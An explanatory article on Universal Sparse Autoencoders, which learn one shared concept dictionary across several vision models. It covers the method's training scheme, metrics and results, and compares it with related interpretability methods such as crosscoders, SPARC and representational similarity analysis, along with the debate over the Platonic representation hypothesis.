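# Harrish Thasarathan's Universal Sparse Autoencoders: related methods, reception and limitations

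## What a Universal Sparse Autoencoder is and what it found

A Universal Sparse Autoencoder (USAE) is a small neural network that describes the internal workings of several larger neural networks using one shared set of concepts. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for models that process images. Harrish Thasarathan is a graduate researcher in computer vision at York University in Toronto and is also affiliated with the Vector Institute, an AI research institute there. The co-authors are Julian Forsyth, Thomas Fel, Matthew Kowal and Konstantinos Derpanis, who supervises Thasarathan at York.

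The group presented *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* as a poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. In the lay summary on the conference page, they ask whether vision models with different designs, training data and tasks learn the same basic visual concepts. This is hard to determine by inspection because what a model has learned exists only as large arrays of unlabelled numbers. Earlier researchers extracted concepts from each model separately and then looked for matches. A Universal Sparse Autoencoder (USAE) learns the concepts of all the models together in a single training run, so the matching happens during training. The group also connects the search for shared concepts to risk mitigation and regulation, though their experiments cover only vision models.

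### Activations, superposition and sparse codes

A vision transformer, the type of model Thasarathan and colleagues studied, divides an image into small square patches. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each patch. In the models they used, each vector has up to 768 entries.

Single entries of such a vector are often hard to interpret, because the images that make one entry large tend to show several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than the vector has entries by assigning each feature a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm as long as only a few features are present in any patch.

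A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It has two parts. An encoder turns the activation vector a into a much longer vector z, the code, in which nearly all entries are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the code:

â = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + zₘDₘ

Each Dₖ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the set of these directions is the dictionary. Each position k in the code is a latent. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together until â is close to a across many inputs.

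The USAE builds on the TopK autoencoder, a variant that Gao and colleagues published in 2024. It enforces sparsity by keeping the K largest values in the code and setting the rest to zero. If the encoder yields (0.2, 1.4, 0, 0.9, 0.3) and K is 2, the code becomes (0, 1.4, 0, 0.9, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the activations as 1.4D₂ + 0.9D₄. Because each patch gets so few terms, training favours directions that capture patterns found across many images. Each position in the code is called a latent. A person can look at the patches on which a latent takes a high value and judge what it represents, for instance "dog face". The literature calls that judgement a concept.

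The usual measure of how well the decoder does is R², the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

R² = 1 − ‖A − Â‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²

Here A is the true activations, Â the reconstructed activations, and Ā the average activations. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0.

### How training ties the models together

When two SAEs are trained separately on two models, their latent numbers don't correspond. Latent 12 might respond to grass in one and to keyboards in the other. Training doesn't penalize this mismatch, because reordering an SAE's latents along with their dictionary entries leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

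A USAE removes this freedom. Each model i has its own encoder Eᵢ and its own dictionary Dᵢ, but every encoder writes into a code with the same numbered positions and every decoder reads from it. Anthropic's crosscoders, which merge the activations of all models into one joint code, pursue a similar goal by another route. One training step of a USAE with M models runs as follows:

1. Pass a batch of images through all M models and collect their activations A₁, …, A_M.
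2. Pick one model i at random.
3. Encode that model's activations alone: Zᵢ = TopK(Eᵢ(Aᵢ)).
4. Decode this one code with every dictionary, which gives a reconstruction ZᵢDⱼ for each model j.
5. Add up the errors: L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZᵢDⱼ‖.
6. Adjust Eᵢ and Dᵢ to reduce L, and leave the encoders and dictionaries of the other models as they are.

Because of the last step, the alignment comes from the encoders. The dictionary Dᵢ appears in only one term of the sum, the one in which model i's code rebuilds model i's own activations. Since training changes Dᵢ only when model i is the chosen model, it never adapts to another model's code. The encoder Eᵢ produces the code Zᵢ, which appears in all M terms. With three models, one term trains Eᵢ to produce a code from which Dᵢ can rebuild model i's activations, and the other two train it to produce a code that works with the other two dictionaries as they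 currently stand. If "grass" is at position 12 in those dictionaries, the loss falls when Eᵢ also puts grass at position 12, and Dᵢ then adapts to the codes from Eᵢ.

The scheme is also cheap. Three models allow nine pairings of an encoder with a decoder, and each step computes only three of them.

The loss rewards a code from model i that decodes well into model j, but it has no term that compares the two models' codes with each other. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, call decoding well across models translation and agreement between the codes concept consistency, and they classify the USAE as a method that trains for translation. A method can achieve translation without concept consistency because a dictionary with thousands of directions in a space of 768 dimensions is highly redundant, so different codes may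 produce nearly the same activations. Despite the name *universal*, the models also do not strictly share one dictionary. As *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, the dictionaries are aligned by index number, and each model keeps its own encoder and decoder.

### The experiment with three vision models

Thasarathan and colleagues trained their USAE on three models with different training methods. DINOv2, from Meta, learns from images without labels. SigLIP, from Google, learns to match images with captions. The third is a vision transformer (ViT) trained conventionally to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They trained the USAE only on final-layer activations, using the ImageNet training images, and kept the validation images for evaluation. The code had 6,144 latents, eight times the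 length of the largest activation vector, and training took about three days on a single graphics processor.

So that one code could serve all three models, Thasarathan and colleagues standardised each model's activations, using means and standard deviations estimated from 1,000 random samples. The activations differ in scale, and without this step the model with the largest values would dominate the summed loss. They also resampled DINOv2's grid of patches to match the 16-by-16-pixel patches of the other two, so that a given position refers to the same part of the image in every model. SigLIP has no class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image, so they dropped it from the other two models' activations.

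Thasarathan and colleagues also made one change to the standard TopK recipe. They replaced the squared error with the absolute error, which they found improved both training and interpretability. The official code includes another loss term with a weight of 0.1, according to the replication details in *SPARC* (2025), a later method that used the USAE as a baseline. In TopK autoencoders, such a term is meant to revive latents that have stopped firing.

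*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* reports an R² of 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for ViT when each model's code is used to rebuild that model's own activations. Ordinary SAEs trained on one model at a time reached about 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the other two, so sharing a code loses little of the variance for DINOv2 and roughly a tenth for SigLIP and ViT. Cross-reconstruction, in which a code from one model rebuilds the activations of another, gave values between 0.25 and 0.45. These are well above zero, and the paper presents them as a sign of shared features, but they are also well below the self-reconstruction values.

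The 100 latents that contribute most to the reconstruction cover a wide range of concepts, including the colours yellow and blue, thin and wiry objects, the background behind birds, bolts (both metal and rubber), dog faces without the eyes, the open jaws of animals, and the faces of animals in a group. Because the training data consist of patches, a latent fires on a region of an image rather than the whole image. In a photograph of bottle caps arranged like a checkerboard, for example, the latent for blue fires on each blue cap.

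Some of these concepts carry over to images unlike those in the training set. The USAE was trained only on ImageNet, yet its latent for animal jaws also fires on human jaws in a collection of celebrity portraits. A latent for checkerboards, whose strongest ImageNet examples include crosswords and sudoku puzzles, fires on tiles in a collection of textures. The evidence is a set of selected pictures, with no count of how many latents transfer this well.

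### Measuring how far the models share a latent

How much of the code the models share cannot be determined from pictures, so *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* defines two measures. Both are based on whether a latent fires for a model on a given patch, meaning that its value exceeds a threshold.

Firing entropy captures how evenly a latent's firings spread over the models. Let pᵢ be the share of all firings of a latent that come from model i. Then

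FE = −(1 / log M) · Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Dividing by log M keeps FE between 0 and 1. With three models, if the latent fires equally often in each, every pᵢ is 1/3, the sum is log 3, and FE is 1. If it fires equally often in two models and never in the third, the shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and FE is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. If it fires in only one model, FE is 0.

The observed distribution has two peaks, one at 1 and one at about 0.6. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents are at the maximum, and few fall below 0.2. Thasarathan et al. interpret the lower peak as a group of concepts that favour two models over the third. The peak's position fits that interpretation but does not prove it. An even split between two models has an entropy of about 0.63, but a latent with 77% of its firings in one model and the rest split evenly between the other two has an entropy of about 0.64, and the histogram cannot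 distinguish these cases.

Entropy has a second blind spot, in that it only counts firings. A latent that fired on 500 patches of grass in one model, 500 patches of sky in another and 500 patches of fur in the third would score a perfect 1. The co-fire proportion closes this gap. A co-fire is a patch on which the latent fires in all three models at once, and the proportion for model i is

CFPᵢ = (number of co-fires) / (number of firings in model i)

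Over the 1,000 most important latents, the average co-firing proportion was 0.344 for SigLIP, 0.326 for ViT and 0.266 for DINOv2, or 0.312 overall. This is far above chance. If a latent fired independently on 1% of patches in each model, the proportion would be one in 10,000. Still, when an important latent fires in one model, it does not fire in at least one of the others more than two thirds of the time on average. Agreement is much higher at the top of the range, where roughly the first 100 latents co-fire 50 to 80% of the time, although a figure caption gives 60 to 80% for the first 200. Universal Sparse Autoencoders describes a spectrum from widely shared to model-specific concepts, which seems a fair description of these numbers.

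They also infer from DINOv2's lower average that SigLIP and ViT share more concepts with each other. This is harder to follow, because the number of co-fires for any one latent is the same whichever model one starts from. A lower proportion for DINOv2 therefore shows only that the latent fires more often in DINOv2. A pairwise count would be needed to tell whether latents fire together in SigLIP and ViT when they don't fire in DINOv2.

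The most striking claim in the paper is that the most universal concepts are also the most important. Importance here means energy, the squared length of a latent's average contribution to the reconstruction:

Energy(k) = ‖mean(zₖ) · Dₖ‖²

The correlation between a latent's energy and its number of co-fires is 0.63 across all latents and 0.89 among those with at least 1,000 co-fires. Frequent firing accounts for part of this correlation, because it raises a latent's average value, and therefore its energy, and also gives it more opportunities to co-fire. Correlating energy with the co-fire *proportion* would have been more informative, because the proportion does not automatically grow with the number of firings. Energy also measures a latent's importance for reconstructing the activations, not its importance for the model's final output.

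### Concepts specific to one model

The few latents with very low entropy indicate what one model represents and the others do not. Those specific to DINOv2 mostly concern space and geometry. They respond to lines that converge on a vanishing point, scenes viewed at an angle from the left or right, groups of objects at different depths, and the corners and top faces of box-shaped objects. The latents specific to SigLIP combine pictures with writing. The project page for *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows one that fires on both star shapes and the word "star". Another fires on musical instruments and printed notes.

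Thasarathan and colleagues attribute both groups to how the models were trained. DINOv2's training rewards consistent output across different crops and views of the same image, which should encourage it to learn geometry, while SigLIP's training ties images to text. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The models also differ in their training data, and the experiment did not vary one factor while holding the others fixed.

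A further technique, coordinated activation maximization, shows how each model represents a concept that they share. Activation maximization is an established method in which a computer starts from an arbitrary image and changes it step by step until some chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. The coordinated version does this once for each model, always for the same latent k:

xᵢ* = argmaxₓ [ zᵢₖ(x) − λR(x) ]

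The term zᵢₖ(x) is the value of latent k when model i processes image x, and R is a penalty, with weight λ, that keeps the image from degenerating into noise. The result is three synthetic images for one latent, which can be compared side by side. For simple concepts such as curves, DINOv2's images show the pattern at a noticeably larger scale than the other models' images do. For a latent that the authors had labelled "brown grass" from its heatmaps, some of the images contain birds. Evidently the latent also responds to animals that tend to stand in such grass, which the heatmaps alone had not revealed.

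### Overlap with separately trained autoencoders

To test whether a USAE finds the same concepts as an SAE trained on one model alone, Thasarathan and his coauthors trained a separate SAE for each model and compared its dictionary with the USAE's dictionary for that model. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall one-to-one assignment, and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity of the two directions exceeded 0.5. By this criterion, 38% of the USAE's concepts had a match in the SAE for ViT, 26% in the one for DINOv2 and 23% in the one for SigLIP. Random dictionaries with the same mean and variance produced no matches.

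A cosine of 0.5 is a moderate threshold. It corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so two directions that barely pass still differ considerably. Even so, most of the USAE's concepts have no counterpart. Thasarathan et al. interpret the result to mean that joint training preserves a meaningful part of what single-model training finds and also brings out concepts that might not emerge without it. They argue that the joint loss selects for concepts that every model represents well, whereas an SAE for one model will learn anything that helps reconstruct that model's activations. In support, they report that the overlap is higher among the 1,000 latents that co-fire most.

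Random initialization may also explain some of the mismatch, since two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points learn partly different dictionaries. The comparison does not include such a repeated run as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the missing 62 to 77% is due to joint training.

### Limitations that the authors acknowledge

The first of three limitations that Thasarathan and colleagues list is that results become sensitive to the training settings as the number of models grows. They had to search over many configurations to find one that worked well. The loss may be part of the reason. With M models, M − 1 of the M terms that shape an encoder concern other models' activations, so self-reconstruction carries less weight with each added model. The term "universal" should be understood in a limited sense, because the published experiment covers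 only three models, all transformers.

They also studied only the final layer of each model, which they describe as a tractable first step. They leave concepts in earlier layers, and the question of which layers correspond across models, for future work. A small percentage of the latents made no sense to them on inspection. These latents may still mix several features in superposition, or they may be useful to the model in a way that people find hard to recognise. SAEs for single models have the same problem, and the authors expect progress on it to come largely from research on those SAEs.

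## What it means for two models to share a concept

Two models can share a concept in at least four senses, and a pair may share it in one sense but not another. The distances between inputs may follow a similar pattern in both models' representations. Individual units in the two models may respond to the same inputs, which a researcher can check by matching units after training. A single joint code may reconstruct the activations of both models, as in a crosscoder. Or each model's own encoder may activate the same latent for the same input, as in a USAE.

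### Similar geometry

Neuroscientists faced the problem of comparing systems before AI researchers did. To test a computer model of vision against a brain, they needed to know which unit of the model corresponds to which neuron or point in a brain scan, and they usually couldn't tell. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a method, RSA, that doesn't require this knowledge. RSA measures how differently one system responds to each pair of inputs, collects these differences in a table, and compares that table with another system's, so it never compares activations across systems. In the basic form that *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes, the table is symmetric and has zeros on the diagonal, because an input does not differ from itself.

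Suppose model A responds to pictures of a dog, a wolf and a car with the activations (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 5). Model B has three entries per vector and responds with (0, 2, 3), (1, 2, 3) and (5, 2, 0). The distances are:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| dog and wolf | 1 | 1 |
| dog and car | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| wolf and car | 5 | 5 |

The correlation between the two columns is 1, so the representations are equivalent under RSA. The researcher did not need to know that A's second entry behaves like B's first.

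RSA compares whole representations and does not identify the concepts in them. The distances show that both models place the car far from the animals, but not why. One model might separate the pictures by fur and the other by whether the background is grass or road. Their tables could still match if the animals in the test set always stand on grass.

A later index, centered kernel alignment (CKA), has the same limitation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommended it for neural networks. If X and Y hold the two models' activations for the same inputs, with the average of each column subtracted, the linear version is

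CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that this equals a comparison of two tables of similarities between inputs, which connects CKA to RSA. With CKA they could match up the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, where earlier indices failed.

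Kornblith and colleagues deliberately designed CKA to stay the same when either activation space is rotated or uniformly rescaled. They did not make it invariant to every invertible linear transformation, because such an index would give the same score to any two full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, which would make it useless for wide networks. But a rotation moves every direction in a model's dictionary, including whichever one stands for "grass", without changing CKA, so CKA cannot identify the direction that carries a concept.

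### Units matched after training

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Amil Dravid and colleagues looked for correspondences between single neurons across eight vision models, some that classify or encode images and some that generate them. For each neuron they recorded an activation map, which shows how strongly the neuron responds at each position in an image. They resized the maps to a common grid and computed the correlation between neurons of different models over 1,600 generated images. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches, and then grouped neurons that duplicate each other.

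About 50 concepts typically emerged, including object contours, object parts and colours. Because some of the models generate images, Dravid and colleagues could also produce pictures that activate a matched neuron. In one case, these pictures showed that a neuron responds to red, although the example photographs had suggested hats. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, a 2026 paper, applies the idea to language models as well, matching neurons in model families from about 400 million to 14 billion parameters.

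Unlike RSA, neuron matching gives concrete correspondences, but it can find only concepts that a single neuron represents in every model. If one model spreads "grass" over forty neurons, as we would expect from superposition, it may be that none of them correlates well with any neuron in another model. The filter is also relative, so two neurons can pass it as each other's best match without matching closely.

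*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) removed the restriction to single neurons. Its method is the most direct forerunner of the USAE paper, which Matthew Kowal and Konstantinos Derpanis also co-authored. Kowal and colleagues first extracted concepts from each of four video models separately, by clustering activations into groups that correspond to regions of a video. They then looked for "Rosetta concepts", sets of four concepts, one per model, that cover the same regions. Each set's score is the area all four concepts cover divided by the area at least one covers.

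They found 40 sets, with an average score of 17.1 out of 100, compared with 0.6 across all possible sets. The gap is less impressive than it looks because they had discarded every combination that scored below 15. Still, requiring four regions to overlap at once is demanding, and the matches include concepts that track an object through a video in models trained for quite different tasks.

The computation needed for this search rises steeply with the number of models. If each of four models has 100 concepts, there are 100 million sets of four to score. Kowal and colleagues reduced the number of sets by considering only the most important 15% of concepts and by dropping weak pairs before forming larger sets, but they still list the computation as a limitation. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* gives this computation as a reason to build the matching into training.

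### One joint code

Anthropic's crosscoders also build the matching into training, though Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) started from a problem within a single model. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, they set out to describe features that span several layers of a language model. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. Two neighbouring layers therefore work almost like parallel branches, and each may compute part of the same feature. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on one layer's output has access to only part of such a feature.

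A simpler problem is duplication. Once a layer writes a feature into the residual stream, the feature may stay there for many layers, and a separate SAE at each layer will learn it again. In a hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, three features that persist over several layers become 13 latents when each layer has its own SAE, while an ideal crosscoder would need only three.

A crosscoder reads all L layers at once. Its encoder adds up a contribution from each layer:

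f(x) = ReLU(E₁a₁(x) + E₂a₂(x) + … + E_L a_L(x) + b)

Here aₗ(x) is the activation vector at layer l for input x, Eₗ is that layer's encoder matrix, b is a constant vector, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result f(x) is one code for all the layers. Each layer then has its own dictionary Dₗ and constant cₗ for the reconstruction:

âₗ(x) = f(x)Dₗ + cₗ

The loss has two parts:

Loss = Σₗ ‖aₗ(x) − âₗ(x)‖² + Σₖ fₖ(x) · (‖D₁ₖ‖ + … + ‖D_Lₖ‖)

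The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second keeps the code sparse by penalizing each active latent k in proportion to the sum of its decoder norms (the lengths of its directions) over the layers. A latent with a direction of length 3 in one layer and 4 in another gets a penalty of 7 per unit of activation, whereas using the length of the two directions joined into a single vector would give only 5. A latent with a direction of length 5 in a single layer gets a penalty of 5 under either rule. The sum therefore penalizes latents relatively more for spreading over layers, which helps when the aim is to find latents specific to one layer or one model. It also keeps the loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs.

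Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs on an 18-layer model. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss. But each of its latents has an encoder and a decoder at all 18 layers, so it takes as much computation as 18 SAE latents. To reach the same loss, the crosscoder needed about twice the training compute at large budgets. It did much better when they counted how many latents must be active to describe the whole model at once, because one crosscoder latent can replace many duplicates. Lindsey and colleagues present these results as preliminary, on the level of a lab meeting.

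Most latents peaked at one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers before and after. This fits cross-layer superposition, but a feature that one layer produces and the next amplifies would look the same, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. The directions also drifted from layer to layer, even where the decoder norm stayed large. Yun and colleagues had earlier treated a feature as the same in two layers if it had the same direction in both. In a crosscoder, a feature counts as the same if it activates on the same inputs. Only this second criterion works for models whose activation vectors differ in size, because they have no common space in which to compare directions.

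### The same latent in a crosscoder and a USAE

To compare two models, one replaces the layers in these formulas with models. The crosscoder then combines evidence from both models before it computes the code, while each encoder of a USAE has to produce a code from one model alone. Take a single latent for "grass" and two image patches, and suppose for simplicity that both methods have learned the same encoder weights, with no constants and no competition from other latents:

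| Patch | Evidence from A | Evidence from B | Crosscoder code | USAE code from A | USAE code from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The crosscoder's code is 4 for both patches, although the models agree on patch 1 and disagree on patch 2. In the USAE, the latent fires for both models on patch 1 but only for A on patch 2, so its co-fire proportion is 1/2 for A and 1 for B.

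With a crosscoder, researchers usually judge how specific a latent is from its decoder norms. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give the usual measure, the relative decoder norm:

Rₖ = ‖Dₖ in A‖ / (‖Dₖ in A‖ + ‖Dₖ in B‖)

If the grass direction has length 3 in A and length 1 in B, R is 0.75, so the latent is biased towards A. A value of 0.5 means the latent is shared evenly, and a value near 1 or 0 means it belongs to A or B respectively. R is a single number for the latent over all the data, so it cannot distinguish patch 1 from patch 2. Clear-cut values are also rare between different models. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average R of 0.89. They attribute this to the joint loss, which favours latents that help to reconstruct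 both models' activations.

One can inspect the two models' contributions to a crosscoder's code separately, but training never requires either contribution to be sufficient on its own. If A's activations already reveal the grass reliably, the encoder can ignore B's, even when B represents grass just as well. A zero contribution from B is therefore weak evidence that B lacks the concept. A zero from B's encoder in a USAE is stronger evidence, though the encoder may have failed to detect the concept.

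The USAE reconstructs activations less well as a result. Suppose model B represents printed words and model A does not. A crosscoder can encode the words from B in the joint code and reconstruct B well. A USAE code computed from A contains no information about the words, so the reconstruction of B will miss them however long the training runs. Part of the gap between self-reconstruction and cross-reconstruction in the USAE experiment may come from real differences of this kind. The crosscoder is the better design for describing two models completely, while the USAE is better for measuring where they agree.

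*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* describes crosscoders as a concurrent method for comparing one model before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), and presents the USAE as a method for distinct architectures. This description of crosscoders is too narrow. Lindsey and colleagues state that a crosscoder can find features shared by any models, in any number that computing power allows. They also trained one on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, then grouped the latents by where their decoder norms were large. One group covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the later layers. The middle layers had two groups, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models.

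The description is more accurate about how people used crosscoders. The most detailed comparison in Anthropic's note is between a model and its fine-tuned version, Claude 3 Sonnet. As late as February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote that crosscoders had only been used for such comparisons, and presented their own work as the first across architectures. Their account leaves out the run on three model sizes, unless models of different sizes count as a single architecture.

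### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If models trained in different ways share concepts, it may be because they are all approaching the same picture of the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more data and tasks. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the networks converge on a model of the reality that produces both.

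"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" mainly uses a geometric measure of similarity. For each input, it lists the k inputs that a model places nearest to it, does the same for a second model, and computes the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. If k is 10 and the lists have two inputs in common, the score is 0.2. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks were also more similar to each other. When language models were given captions and vision models the corresponding images, better language models agreed more with the vision models.

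Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. In that world, certain learners represent observations so that the similarity of any two reflects how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. This quantity is the same for pictures and words, so the learners end up with the same similarities. Real photographs and captions do not correspond to events this exactly, a limitation Huh and colleagues discuss. They also leave open whether the agreement they measured between vision and language, at most 0.16 out of 1, is strong or weak.

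Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that the measured similarity between vision and language models reflects only coarse agreement. The original test used 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so few that the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. Among millions of pairs, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption that mentions the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement between DINOv2 and a language model on the k = 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so a larger collection does not by itself remove agreement. The agreement between vision and language also held steady when k was set to 1% of the collection's size, which supports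 the view that the two kinds of model share broad categories.

Measured agreement also depends on the choice of index. On ImageNet, agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58% when measured by RSA. Koepke and colleagues attribute this difference to the weight CKA gives to the few largest directions of variation, whereas RSA compares the whole ordering of distances.

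In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that similarity scores such as CKA rise with the width of the models even when the representations are unrelated, and that taking the best match over many pairs of layers inflates the scores of deep models. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of inputs many times and measuring how much similarity remains by chance. After the correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for global measures. Models still agreed about which inputs are neighbours, but not about the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that neighbourhoods of ten in about a thousand inputs are still coarse. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), corrected agreement across 204 pairs of models likewise weakens as the test demands closer similarity.

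Other critics object to drawing conclusions about reality from agreement between models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models might converge on a common statistical model but denies that this establishes a single underlying reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations could not converge to the probability distribution of events in the world, because that distribution is not itself a representation.

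Most of this criticism concerns comparisons between vision and language models, so it does not rule out the USAE's result. All three models in that experiment process images, and Koepke and colleagues find that vision models do agree with each other in detail. But a shared dictionary would not prove the Platonic hypothesis even for vision. USAE training is meant to produce some alignment. The three models also received the same ImageNet pictures during the experiment, and regularities in those pictures could explain the shared latents without any wider convergence.

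Shared latents do not imply shared geometry either. Suppose two models both have a latent for grass and one for trees, and these fire on the same patches with a value of 1. In model A, the two dictionary directions are at right angles, and a patch of grass lies 1.41 from a patch of trees. In model B, the angle is 20 degrees and the distance is 0.35. The distances differ by a factor of four even though the codes are identical. Huh and colleagues formulate the Platonic hypothesis in terms of such distances.

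The claim is also about a trend, which a USAE trained once on three fixed models cannot show. A more direct test would be to train USAEs on several groups of models, from weak to strong, and measure whether co-firing rises with ability. Untrained networks could serve as a baseline for how much agreement the method produces by itself.

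## How accurate, aligned and stable the shared dictionary is

A shared dictionary can support conclusions about several models only if it reconstructs each model's activations well, if a latent stands for the same concept in all of them, and if a second training run finds the same concepts. Three research groups have compared USAE with newer methods on accuracy and alignment, but each group designed one of those methods and may have tuned it more carefully than USAE. The evidence on stability comes from SAEs trained on one model at a time.

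### Accuracy

In the original experiment, USAE's R² for reconstructing a model's own activations averaged 0.66 over the three vision models, compared with about 0.73 for separate SAEs. Jinchi Zhu and Tie Luo repeated the comparison on the same three models in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* and measured 0.61 for USAE and 0.71 for separate SAEs. Across the two experiments, sharing a code reduced the variance explained by about 7 to 10 percentage points.

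The two papers' results agree less closely on cross-reconstruction, where Zhu and Luo measured an average of 0.20 for USAE and Thasarathan and colleagues had reported 0.25 to 0.45. SPARC did better than USAE at cross-reconstruction, with 0.41, but worse at self-reconstruction, with 0.55.

Zhu and Luo object that nobody can reuse the separate dictionaries of USAE and SPARC for another model. Their alternative, GB-SAE, uses fixed random projections to map all activations into a common 768-dimensional space, then passes them through a single encoder. A learned gate divides each latent between one shared dictionary and a private dictionary for each model. The shared dictionary alone had a reconstruction score of 0.54, which they present as far better than the cross-reconstruction of USAE and SPARC. But that score measures how well a model's own code rebuilds its activations, whereas cross-reconstruction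 starts from another model's code. GB-SAE's total of 0.60 is the comparable figure, and it is practically the same as USAE's 0.61.

The work described so far concerns vision. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained the competing methods on four language models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Language models split text into tokens differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. Ognev and colleagues therefore matched the shortest stretches of text that all four models share and kept each model's activations at the last token of each stretch. This gave four million aligned positions in English web text.

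Their own method, SharedSAE, combines ideas from USAE and SPARC. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and in about half of the training steps all the models jointly select which latents may be active. In the other half, one randomly chosen model selects for all of them, so that the encoder of a single model also works alone. The table gives the share of variance explained, averaged over the four models:

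| Method | Own activations | Another model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | – |
| SharedSAE, one model selects | 0.803 | – |
| SharedSAE, all models select | 0.799 | 0.749 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| SPARC, all models select | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| SPARC, one model selects | 0.613 | – |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – |

USAE thus works on language models, again losing 7 points. The low averages for the crosscoder and for SPARC with one model selecting are mostly due to Gemma, whose activations are on a very different scale from the others'. On the other three models, the crosscoder explains 68 to 69% of the variance and SPARC 73 to 75%. USAE explains at least 74% for every model.

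The scores in the last column are inflated for SharedSAE and SPARC, because the target model's activations help select the latents, whereas USAE's code comes from the other model alone. As a simpler baseline, Ognev and colleagues fitted a linear map directly from one model's activations to another's, without a dictionary, and it explained 61% of the variance. USAE's 64% is only slightly better, so most of its cross-reconstruction on these models reflects a linear relationship that exists without any sparse concepts.

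A reconstruction can have a high R² and still lose information the model uses. To test for this, Ognev and colleagues replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured how well the model predicted the next token. On a scale where replacing the activations with their average scores 0 and leaving them unchanged scores 1, separate SAEs scored 0.963, SharedSAE 0.957 and USAE 0.925.

USAE's accuracy depended heavily on how long it was trained. It explained 60% of the variance after 8 passes through the data, 73% after 32 and 76% after 64, so a short run can make it look much worse than it is. The USAE in this comparison was also a reimplementation. According to one appendix of the paper, it was needed because no code had been released, but according to another, it follows the released code step by step.

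### Alignment

In *SPARC*, Ali Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues credit USAE with showing that several models can share a sparse code. Their main criticism is that nothing forces the models to use the same latents for the same input.

SPARC adds each latent's scores across the models and keeps the K latents with the highest totals for every model. Suppose K is 2 and the encoders of models A and B give four latents the scores (3, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 2.5). If each model selected alone, A would keep latents 1 and 3, and B would keep 3 and 4. The summed scores are (3, 1, 4, 3.5), so SPARC keeps latents 3 and 4 for both models. A's code becomes (0, 0, 2, 1) and B's becomes (0, 0, 2, 2.5), which means A loses the latent it responded to most strongly. In each training step, SPARC also reconstructs every model's activations from every model's code.

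To measure alignment, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test images on which a latent has its highest values in one model and counted the labels that people had given those images. They did the same for a second model and compared the counts:

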